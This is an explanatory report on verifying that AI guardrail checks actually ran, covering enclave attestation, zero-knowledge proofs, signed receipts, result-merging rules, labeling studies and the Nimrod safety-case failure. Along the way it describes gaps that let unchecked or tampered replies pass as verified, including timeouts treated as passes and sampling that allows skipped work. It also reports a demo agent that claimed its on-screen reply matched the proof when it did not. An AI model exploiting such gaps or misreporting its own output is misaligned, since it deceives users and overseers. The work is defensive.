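Jin and colleagues tried the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it in a Nitro Enclave with two different checks, the content classifier Llama Guard 3 and a fact checker called Loki. They then tampered with the system in three ways:

| What they changed | What revealed the change | Detected |
|---|---|---|
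| A line of the check's code | The measurement didn't match | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed document | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | The hash didn't match | 100 of 100 |

The mathematics predicts perfect scores, so these tests mainly show that the researchers implemented it correctly. They don't show how well the system would resist an attacker who leaves the code, the document and the reply intact and looks for a weakness elsewhere.

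The enclave slowed everything down by 25 to 38 per cent:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing a reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Times varied widely between requests, so these percentages are rough. Creating the proof added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5 milliseconds. The averages add up to about 3.5 seconds for a chat reply with its check and proof, compared with 2.5 seconds for a reply without a proof on an ordinary server. Most customers would probably tolerate the extra second.

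The server for the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of the server it was compared with, which is one of AWS's smallest at $0.0104 an hour. The enclave needs a larger server mainly because it has to hold the whole program and its operating system in memory. A bank could easily afford this, but the expense might matter to a hobbyist who runs a free chatbot.

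### What a valid proof leaves open

The project's website warns that a proof "does not prove that the response is safe". A proof would be just as valid if Llama Guard 3 had wrongly passed the reply, and Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe test items.

The proof also didn't cover Llama Guard 3 itself. The wrapper called the classifier through an outside service, so the measurement covered only the code that made the call, and the user had to trust the service to run the right model. The bank would have the same problem with its rented filters. It could prove that its software sent the reply to the provider's personal-data filter and acted on the answer, but it couldn't prove what the provider did in between.

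Even if the check runs inside the enclave, a proof may not show whether it finished. Suppose the bank's wrapper is written to let a reply through when the grounding check times out. If the check timed out on the mortgage reply, the wrapper would still produce a valid proof, because it did what its published code specifies. The proof would look the same if the wrapper never extracted the text of the PDF. A careful reader of the code could discover that both gaps were possible, but not whether either affected this reply.

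The bank could fix this by having the wrapper hash its six-entry record along with the question and the reply. A customer would then have proof that the published program recorded the grounding check as "failed" and the PDF as "skipped". The record could still be wrong if an outside service returned a normal verdict after a failed scan, as Fiddler's does by default.

In Jin and colleagues' main design, every reply gets a fresh proof. In their Telegram demonstration, the agent provides a proof only when the user asks for one or when the agent decides that the question is important enough. A user who gets one proof in a conversation of 20 replies has evidence about only that reply. If the bank worked this way, it should report how many of its replies came with proofs and how many of those proofs were valid.

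The demonstration also leaves the user's question out of the hash, which matters most for short replies. "Yes, that's covered by your policy" could be accurate for one question and wrong for another, and the proof wouldn't show which one the customer asked.

In the demonstration's printed example, the reply shown to the user also differs from the text in the proof. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token and wants the answer attested. The agent advises against it and claims that the proof contains its exact reply. But after an initial "No", the reply on screen continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the text in the proof continues "Do not put the whole". A user who hashed the reply on screen would find that it didn't match the proof. The agent had to write its answer once for the proof and again for the user, so it may simply have reworded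 it. The meaning hardly changed here, but the example shows why ordinary software, not the model, should choose the text that goes into the proof.

Jin and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer can defeat a public check and still produce valid proofs. They want users to insist on checks that researchers have tested widely, since most people can't judge a check from its code.

The user must also trust AWS to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. Jin and colleagues point out that an operator who already rents servers from AWS doesn't have to trust anyone new. This is less reassuring for the bank's customers, who didn't choose AWS. If the bank also rents its filters from AWS, the same company supplies the filters and vouches for the program that calls them.

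*TEE Anchor* (2026) and *πCreds* (2026) describe attacks, published since 2025, that let someone with physical access to a server extract its secrets, including the key that signs attestations. A proof from a guarded data centre therefore deserves more trust than one from a machine in the operator's own office.

### Four alternatives

Other researchers have tried to prove different things about an AI system's output. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted execution environments to show that a reply came from a model with a known score on a safety test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proves a model's test results with mathematics alone. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed links between requests and replies. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) produces a signed record of everything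 an agent tries to do.

| Approach | What a valid proof shows | Cost in the researchers' tests | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable audits | This reply came from a model with this test score | 2.2 times that of an ordinary CPU, and far more than a GPU | The hardware's maker (AWS in the prototype) |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluations | A model with these secret weights produced these test results | 46 minutes per token for a tiny language model in 2024 | Nobody in particular, if the cryptography and its software are sound |
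| AEX | A named issuer linked this request to this reply | 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify | The issuer |
| KNOX | The agent attempted these actions, and a monitor allowed or blocked each one | Under 1 per cent, on top of the enclave's own cost | Intel and NVIDIA |

Only KNOX directly records the result of a check on a live system. The others could still be useful to the bank, either because they prove something else its customers care about or because someone could adapt them to safety checks.

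### Proving which model wrote the reply

A company having its model audited before launch may not want to show the model to the auditor, and the auditor may not want to show the company the test questions, in case the company trains the model on them. In Schnabl and colleagues' attestable audits, each side instead encrypts its material and loads it into a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result in a public log. When a customer later asks a question, the environment confirms that it has loaded the audited model and then signs the reply along with the score.

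The customer learns how the model performed on the test, but not whether anything checked this reply. In the researchers' trial on a set of chat examples, the model produced toxic output in 2.4 per cent of cases. A customer could receive a toxic reply with a valid proof attached.

The prototype was also very slow. It wrote 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU (the usual chip for language models), so a 1,000-token reply would take about nine minutes. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure seems to leave out the enclave. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support trusted execution to reduce the overhead to about five times.

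Their model had 8 billion parameters, the same as the version of Llama Guard 3 that Jin and colleagues used, and both teams used Nitro Enclaves. Running the classifier inside the enclave would have closed the gap in Jin and colleagues' proof, but would probably have been too slow for a chatbot.

Zero-knowledge proofs need no special hardware. They let a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. In South and colleagues' system, a company publishes a hash of its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It then runs the model on a test and attaches to each answer a proof that a model with those weights produced it. A customer can later challenge the company to prove that a particular reply came from the same model.

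In 2024, cryptographic proof that a check ran was practical only for very small models. Generating a proof took 2.9 seconds for a random forest, which is a simple classifier, and 2,781 seconds for a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, although anyone could verify the language model's proof in 2.69 seconds. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 has 32,000 times as many parameters as that language model.

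South and colleagues suggested dealing with the delay through an approach they call "predict, then prove". The company sends the reply immediately and the proof later, or proves only the replies that customers challenge. This works well for showing which model wrote a reply, but less well for a safety check, because a proof that a classifier rated a reply "safe" doesn't show that it did so before the customer read it. The bank would need separate evidence that the check came first.

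### Cheaper zero-knowledge proofs

These proofs have since become much faster to produce, though some published estimates exaggerate how slow they were. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. The calculation assumes that each token takes 803 seconds. But *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which implies that the 803 seconds covered all of the roughly 2,000 tokens. If so, the proof would take about 13 minutes.

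Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) gives its speed as 110 tokens per second on one high-end GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Counting only the parameters used, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM by *Sable*'s figures, partly because FlashProve ran on a newer chip.

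FlashProve proves which model wrote a reply. Llama Guard 3 is also a language model, so the same method could in principle prove its safety verdict. At FlashProve's speed per parameter, proving that Llama Guard 3 had read the bank's 4,000-character reply would take about five seconds. This is a rough estimate, since the two models have different designs. *Sable* also notes that FlashProve works with a context of 1,024 tokens. The bank's reply would fill nearly all of that and leave little room for the classifier's instructions.

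If somebody built such a system, it would improve on Proof-of-Guardrail because the customer would no longer have to trust AWS or the outside service that runs the classifier.

Producing the proof would still be slow. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast production system needs to read the same text. Song also notes that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas providers normally run models with rounded decimals. The two can give different results, so an honest provider may sometimes be unable to prove a genuine reply. A missing proof would then have to count as "unknown" and not as evidence of cheating.

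Song's alternative proves random samples of the calculation that the provider actually ran, but with its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model, which would change nearly all of the calculation. A safety verdict could depend on a much smaller part, so the bank would want stricter settings. Lowering the share of work that a provider can skip from a half to a tenth makes the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

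A proof about the bank's assistant wouldn't cover its filters, because Song's system leaves out external classifiers unless the provider publishes a separate commitment for each one. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that earlier zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only the core calculation of a single model run, not the rest of the pipeline. For an agent that makes ten tool calls, a proof would need to cover much more than the model.

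### Linking a request to its reply

AEX proves less than any of these systems but is much easier to add to an existing product. The bank's software asks for an attestation by adding a field to its request. The provider answers as usual and adds a signed statement containing hashes of the request and the reply. If a company in between alters either one, the hashes won't match.

Using AEX would fix two weaknesses of the Telegram demonstration. AEX normally includes the question in the signed statement. The bank can also require an attestation, in which case a provider that can't supply one should return an error instead of replying without it. For a streamed reply, each piece of text feeds into a chain of hashes, so the bank can tell if the end is missing.

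Guan also recommends separate labels for different failures. A reply that never had an attestation is "unattested", a stream that stopped early is "truncated", and a reply that doesn't match its signature is "tampered". A bank that recorded all three as "invalid" couldn't tell an attack from a dropped connection.

AEX can record some of what a filter does. If a trusted gateway masks an account number, it can sign a receipt that links the original reply to the masked one and names the policy it applied. But these receipts describe only changes, so a filter that read the whole reply and found nothing to mask would apparently leave no receipt, just like a filter that never ran.

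In Guan's tests, verification took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a simple reply and 1.5 milliseconds for the most complicated case. The tests used a simulator on one computer, so they show little about how AEX would perform across the internet, but the cryptography clearly takes little computing time.

AEX has low overhead because it takes a lot on trust. Like AIREP, it can't stop an issuer from signing something false. Song objects to signed receipts because each one is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This objection is strong when the provider signs its own replies but weaker when an independent gateway signs them. Guan also suggests using a trusted execution environment as the issuer, so that one proof covers both the program and the exchange.

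### Recording every action and verdict

KNOX checks more than an agent's final reply. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise companies testing AI systems before release. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to look up a mortgage balance and email it to her. Before the agent starts, a planning model lists the expected tool calls in order. A monitor then compares each action the agent proposes with that list and blocks any that don't match, such as an email to a stranger. A separate judge model decides whether a disclosure complies with privacy law.

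The monitor records each proposed action, each check and each verdict. The entries form a chain of hashes, as in AIREP, but here the hardware signs the end of the chain. The agent, the judge and the monitor all run inside trusted hardware, with the models on a protected NVIDIA GPU. The proof therefore covers the judge model itself, whereas Jin and colleagues' proof couldn't cover Llama Guard 3.

In the tests, the exact comparisons between proposed and expected tool calls made no mistakes, but the judge made some. It blocked every illegal disclosure by two of the three agent models but only 81.8 per cent of those by the third, and it allowed 90 to 96 per cent of the legal ones. This fits Koch's distinction between rules that software can check and rules that need judgment. The hardware signs the judge's verdicts whether or not they are correct.

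KNOX's proof also only partly covers one of its protections. A tool's own code can make requests to the operating system that the monitor can't see. In 100 test cases involving unauthorised requests, the monitor alone stopped 74, and the monitor combined with operating system filters stopped all 100. The signed document shows which filters the agent was supposed to have, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the system installed them. For the 26 cases the monitor missed, a regulator would therefore have good evidence of the policy but weaker evidence that anything enforced it. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the installed filters to the measurement.

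The recording added less than 1 per cent to the running time. Duddu and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which the overhead of the trusted hardware itself was under 7 per cent. The tools in their tests were stand-ins that returned placeholder data, so KNOX has not yet been tested with a real email account or bank.

KNOX also makes its own failures visible. If it can't produce an attestation for an action, the monitor blocks the action and records an interruption. If the system crashes before the hardware signs the chain, a verifier can recognise the surviving entries as an unfinished run. If the bank's grounding check had been handled this way, a timeout would have appeared in the signed record as a timeout.

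## How partial checks become a claim of full protection

The bank's record of the mortgage request has six entries, two of them incomplete. The customer will probably never see this record, only the reply, perhaps with a green tick or a short phrase beside it. To choose the tick or phrase, a program has to merge the six results into one. A careless merging rule leaves out both gaps, even if every entry is accurate.

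### Two merging rules

For merging, an entry is a "fail" if the check found a violation, a "pass" if it completed and found nothing, and "unknown" if it has no finding. The bank's grounding check has the status "failed" because it timed out, but it counts as unknown here, since it never reached a verdict. An honest rule has three steps:

1. If any entry is a fail, the result is fail.
2. Otherwise, if any entry is unknown, the result is unknown.
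3. Otherwise, the result is pass.

A fail takes priority because no result from the missing checks could cancel it. An unknown takes priority over a pass because a missing check might have found a problem. If the bank runs the missing checks later, an unknown may become a pass or a fail, but the other two results won't change. Abak's AIREP protocol merges its comparisons in the same way, although its middle result is called INCOMPLETE.

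Logicians call this three-valued conjunction, and SQL, the standard language for databases, uses it to combine conditions when data are missing. But SQL treats an unknown result as a pass when it checks whether a table may store a row. It rejects the row only if the condition is false, so a table restricted to customers over 18 can accept a customer whose age is blank.

Much safety-check software also makes that second choice. It reports a fail if any check found a violation and a pass in every other case. Google Cloud's NO_MATCH_FOUND can similarly cover filters that never ran. A programmer can easily write this rule by accident, for example as "if there's a violation, show a warning; otherwise, show a green tick," without noticing that "otherwise" includes every crash and timeout.

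The two rules give different answers for the mortgage request:

| Entry | What happened | Three-step rule | Unknown counts as pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, reply | Found nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Self-harm, reply | Found nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Personal data, reply | Found nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Personal data, PDF | Skipped | Unknown | Pass |
| Prompt attack, question | Found nothing | Pass | Pass |
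| Grounding, reply | Timed out | Unknown | Pass |
| **Merged result** | | **Unknown** | **Pass** |

Six entries with three possible values each give 729 possible records. If unknowns count as passes, 64 of them produce a "pass", including the one in which every check crashed. The three-step rule produces a "pass" for only one record.

Counting every unknown as a fail would be more cautious but inaccurate, because it would report violations that no check had found. The bank can still fail closed by recording "unknown" and blocking the reply.

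The three-step rule goes wrong if a program merges only the results it receives, because the unread PDF would then have no entry. If every result were missing, the program would return a pass, since an empty list contains no fails and no unknowns. The program should treat each entry the inventory requires as unknown until its result arrives.

A merged "fail" can also hide gaps. Google's personal-data filter sets a `findingsTruncated` flag when its list of findings may be incomplete, for instance because the text was too long. If the bank masked every detail on the list but ignored the flag, it could send a reply with other personal details still visible.

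### Two labels for the same reply

Suppose the bank signs its own records and has no outside witness. It could put either of these labels on the mortgage reply:

| Misleading label | Honest label |
|---|---|
| No violations found | Three of five safety checks finished and found nothing. The personal-data check found nothing in this reply (4,000 characters) but did not read the attached PDF (6,000 characters). The check against the bank's documents timed out. The bank wrote and signed this record, and nobody outside the bank has verified it. |

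The misleading label is literally true, since no check found a violation. It would also be true if all five checks had crashed. A customer will probably take it to mean that the bank ran every check it should have and found no violations.

The honest label depends on how the bank counts. The personal-data check returned a finding on the reply, so the bank could say that four of five checks finished, or that four of six entries were complete. "Three of five" is the safest label because it counts a check as finished only if it read everything it was supposed to.

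### What happens over 20 turns

A customer may care more about a whole conversation than about one reply, and small failure rates add up quickly over a conversation. Suppose each of the five checks completes on 99.5 per cent of requests, and the failures are independent, so that a timeout in one check doesn't make any other failure more likely. The probability that all five complete on a single request is 0.995^5, or 97.5 per cent. A conversation of 20 turns needs 100 completed checks, and the probability of getting all of them is:

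0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

About 39 per cent of conversations therefore have at least one gap, even though each check completes 99.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct, but the bank would presumably prefer to advertise the second. Reducing the share of conversations with a gap to 1 per cent would require each check to complete on about 99.99 per cent of requests, which means failing 50 times less often.

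Real failures often aren't independent. If the bank rents all its filters from one provider, a network fault or an expired password could stop all five at once. This changes the result a great deal, even if each check's completion rate stays at 99.5 per cent:

| How the failures happen | Conversations with no gap | Average missed checks in a conversation that has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each check fails independently | 61% | 1.3 of 100 |
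| All five fail together, on separate requests | 90% | 5.2 of 100 |
| All five fail together for a whole conversation | 99.5% | 100 of 100 |

Every row averages half a missed check per conversation. The last row has the fewest affected customers but is arguably the most dangerous. If the checks failed independently, all five would miss the same request only about three times in a trillion, but in a shared outage, an attacker could have a whole conversation with no filters running.

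The bank can count the conversations in which every required check completed, so that it doesn't have to guess about independence. It should also count the conversations in which none of those checks completed, because the last row would look best if judged by the first count alone.

The three-step rule would label a conversation "unknown" whether it missed one check or all 100. For a long conversation, a count is more useful, such as "99 of 100 checks completed; the grounding check timed out on turn 12."

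### What people infer from a missing warning

The bank might prefer to warn customers only when a check finds something. Experiments on news headlines suggest that these warnings would make the replies without them seem more trustworthy.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. Without warnings, people gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tag lowered this to 0.187, but the average for false headlines without a tag rose to 0.229. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people didn't notice the tag.

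A second experiment used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. It asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, and told them that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. The table shows how often people would consider sharing the false ones:

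| Group | False headlines with a "FALSE" stamp | False headlines without a stamp |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When there were only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 per cent of people thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut this to 16.0 per cent.

In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, people had good reason to trust headlines without a stamp more, because 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a rational reader would draw the same inference. But the four unstamped false headlines benefited from that inference too. The figures in the table imply that "FALSE" stamps alone would increase the total sharing of false headlines if fact-checkers stamped fewer than about a third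 of them.

An unmarked reply from the bank would be like an unstamped headline, because customers could mistake it for a verified one even if some checks hadn't finished. The bank should therefore mark replies that completed every check as well as those with violations. However, people shown both kinds of stamp were less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp (35 per cent, compared with about 41 per cent in the group shown no stamps). The bank's customers might similarly distrust a correct answer that was unmarked because the grounding check timed out.

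### Labels on AI-generated content

Studies of labels on AI-generated images have found mixed evidence of the same effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found only "limited evidence" of the effect for political images.

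Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of them with AI images, and labelled three of the AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09, and seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019. The increase was clear only for genuine photographs; for unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which could have been chance. The study shows that partial labelling affects how people see unlabelled images, but it does not show that it makes people more likely to fall for unlabelled fakes.

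People also draw conclusions that a label doesn't support. An "AI-Generated" label describes where an image came from, and an AI image can illustrate a true claim. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. People who saw labels were more sceptical of true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. The labels helped in the case they were meant for, but only slightly. People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without one.

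Pawelczyk and colleagues showed some people the label "AI-generated" and others the label "Misleading", and the two had almost identical effects. If customers react mainly to the presence of a label, the bank's distinction between "skipped" and "timed out" may make little difference to them.

Other labels have had little effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which naming an AI as the author of a policy message did not significantly change how persuasive it was. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photo or an AI image. Many thought even the real photo was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. So the bank shouldn't rely on a notice to protect a customer from a wrong answer about fees.

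None of these experiments tested a label about which safety checks ran, so their numbers don't transfer directly, but the problem of inconsistent labelling does. For Indicator's *ai labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled them inconsistently, so a user who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would often have been wrong.

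### The padlock in the browser

A badge for safety checks would resemble the padlock that web browsers have shown since the 1990s. The padlock means the connection to a website is encrypted, so others on the network can't read or alter what passes through it. A dishonest website, such as a fake bank, can encrypt its connection and show the padlock too.

Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the browser's padlock meant (*It builds trust with the customers*, 2022). Respondents could choose several answers, and only 11 per cent chose a secure connection alone. Another 59 per cent chose a secure connection along with other meanings, such as that the site was safe for entering data, and 30 per cent chose only other meanings.

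The misunderstanding seems to increase trust. Before asking that question, the researchers had shown people a made-up online shop. Among people who mentioned the padlock when explaining their opinion of the shop, 88 per cent of those who misunderstood the icon thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of those who understood it. The survey may exaggerate the padlock's influence, because people who are asked about security look harder for signs of it than they would while shopping.

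Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would replace the lock icon with a more neutral settings icon. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes Google's explanation that misunderstandings of the lock were "so pervasive" that many organisations, including the FBI, published guidance saying the lock doesn't show that a website is safe.

The padlock was accurate, and browsers had displayed it for decades, yet most people still thought it meant more than it did. They would probably misread a shield labeled "5 safety checks" in the same way, even on a reply for which all five had completed.

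Removing such a badge isn't simple either. In the survey, 74 per cent of people who saw the padlock would probably have continued with their order, compared with only 50 per cent of those who saw no icon. People were used to the padlock, so its absence worried some of them. If the bank showed a badge on every complete reply for a year, customers might start to notice when it was missing, which would be useful, but they would also need to know what it covered.

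### Do detailed labels overwhelm people?

One objection to the honest label is that it's too long. Most customers want to know about mortgage fees and may ignore four sentences about character counts and signatures.

In a small but somewhat reassuring study, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three labels for AI images on 105 people, nearly all undergraduates. The basic label read "AI-generated". The second added a description of the image and the name of the AI model, and the longest also warned that the image might not show real events. On a five-point scale, people rated the longest label about 0.7 points clearer than the basic one, and it didn't make them less willing to like or share the image.

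It also didn't change how believable they found the image. Even the longest label was short, and participants had to look at it to rate it. The study shows that people can appreciate a few more details, but not that a hurried customer would read a six-row table.

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues recommend putting the details in a second layer, such as a panel that opens when a user clicks the icon. This keeps the screen tidy, but many people will never open the panel. When the researchers asked where people would click to learn more about the shop's security, only half chose the padlock, and 40 per cent chose the settings icon when it replaced the padlock. Anything a customer might need to act on therefore has to be in the first layer. For the mortgage reply, two sentences would be enough: "We couldn't compare this answer with our own documents. Please confirm the fees before you rely on them."

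Opening the second layer can also mislead people. The panel reassured people about the shop, although its security information concerned only the connection. The bank's panel should therefore list the gaps first, then the completed checks.

### Do honest labels help attackers?

The other objection is about security. If the bank announces that its prompt-attack check has timed out, attackers will know it is a good time to try.

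How much this matters depends on what the bank does when a check can't run. According to its inventory, four of the five checks then block the reply. An attacker who gets a refusal may learn that a filter is down but can't exploit it. Only the grounding check lets the reply through, and an attacker gains little from knowing that an answer hasn't been compared with the bank's documents.

Secrecy also gives limited protection, because an attacker can send a message that the filter normally blocks and see whether it gets through. Still, the bank has no reason to make attacks easier by telling customers why a check failed. An explanation such as "the text exceeded the size limit" would show an attacker how to make the check fail again. Anyone who inspects a web response can read its headers, so an operator that uses LiteLLM could also remove the ":unscanned" mark from replies before they leave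 its servers and keep the mark in its own log.

The PDF is a harder case because a notice on every reply with an attachment would publicize a gap that lasts until a developer fixes it. The bank would remove that gap if it held such replies back, as it intends to under its own policy.

### Different details for different readers

Both objections are much weaker if the bank gives different readers different versions of the record:

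| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Any gap that affects this reply, in plain words | With the reply |
| The bank's engineers | Every entry, with reasons and error codes | Immediately |
| Auditor | Every entry, the inventory and the thresholds withheld from the public | On request, including for past outages |

This is honest only if all three versions have the same merged result. The customer's version can leave out the reasons and thresholds, but if the full record comes to "unknown", the customer's label can't be "passed". An auditor can test this by sampling old replies, working out the correct label for each from the full record, and comparing it with the label the customer saw.

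The bank could still abuse the arrangement by calling every embarrassing outage a security secret. A time limit on secrecy would help. Once engineers have fixed a fault, publishing its dates and the number of affected conversations helps attackers very little, so the bank would need a specific reason to withhold them.

Layering doesn't remove the commercial disadvantage of honesty. A bank that tells customers when a check times out may look less safe than a competitor whose checks fail just as often but whose label always reads "No violations found". Unless customers, auditors or advertising law penalise the competitor, the bank has a reason to copy it.

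## Using check records in a safety case

A label gives a customer information about one reply. The bank also has to convince its board, and perhaps a regulator, that the assistant is safe enough to run at all. Companies in nuclear power, offshore oil and military aviation do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers have started to write similar documents.

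A safety case depends on the system's stated use. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, a guide for organisations that run British military aircraft, ties each case to one application in one operating environment. A case for an assistant that answers questions about mortgage fees wouldn't cover the same assistant if the bank later let it move money.

### The parts of a safety case

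A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the assistant very rarely shows a customer somebody else's personal data". An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that people can test, and each of those needs evidence. A good case also lists the doubts that would defeat it, which safety engineers call defeaters. Part of the bank's case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
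|---|---|---|
| The personal-data check reads everything the assistant sends | Records from live requests | An attachment that the check never read |
| The check catches nearly all the personal data it reads | A test on examples with known answers | A common format, such as scanned pages, that the test left out |
| The bank blocks a reply if the check can't run | A drill in which engineers disconnect the check | A failure that looks like a normal verdict |

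Check records are the main evidence for the first row. They can't support the second, since they don't show what the check missed. The top claim needs all three rows, so it fails for attachments because of the unread PDF, however accurate the check is. The bank could fix the gap or narrow the claim to replies without attachments.

Not every AI safety case needs check records. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "inability" case, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help anyone cause serious harm. If that is true, it hardly matters whether a filter ran. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue that safeguards stop people from using them, and that argument depends on the safeguards being switched on.

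### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew reported a fire warning from the bomb bay eleven minutes after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air. Within a minute, the fire had burned through the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a Mayday, but the aircraft exploded shortly after their last radio message. All 14 people on board died.

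The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009, three years after the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded in the executive summary (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

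The RAF had a chance to find it when the Nimrod's safety case was written, between 2001 and 2005, at a cost of £400,000. Rules introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open.

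The other two parties could have found out by reading the reports, but the ministry's team didn't read them carefully and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". All three organisations assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

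Some entries that looked complete were wrong. The Military Aviation Authority lists several:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| Crews used the duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

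The first error was especially harmful because a reader who believed the area had a suppression system had less reason to worry about a fire there. This aviation error is equivalent to listing an AI output filter that nobody has connected.

BAE Systems responded the day after the review came out with its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The company accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, apologised unreservedly, and said it had already made improvements. The statement didn't address the finding that the company had deliberately withheld information. Haddon-Cave said BAE Systems had been "in denial" throughout his review, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. The Ministry of Defence also apologised.

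*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaign website, accuses Haddon-Cave, who dated the ministry's airworthiness failures to 1998, of ignoring evidence that they began with a 1987 policy. It also argues that the officer whose team commissioned the safety case did more than his predecessors, who should have left him an up-to-date one. These points could change who deserves the blame, but the page doesn't dispute the figures for open and unclassified hazards, and it accepts that the work may have been poorly managed.

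BAE Systems' reports marked the hazards as open, but that information was lost when people summarised the reports at a meeting and others signed without checking. This is the most useful part of the story for AI, because the same thing could happen with the bank's unread PDFs if a manager told the board that "all five checks are in place".

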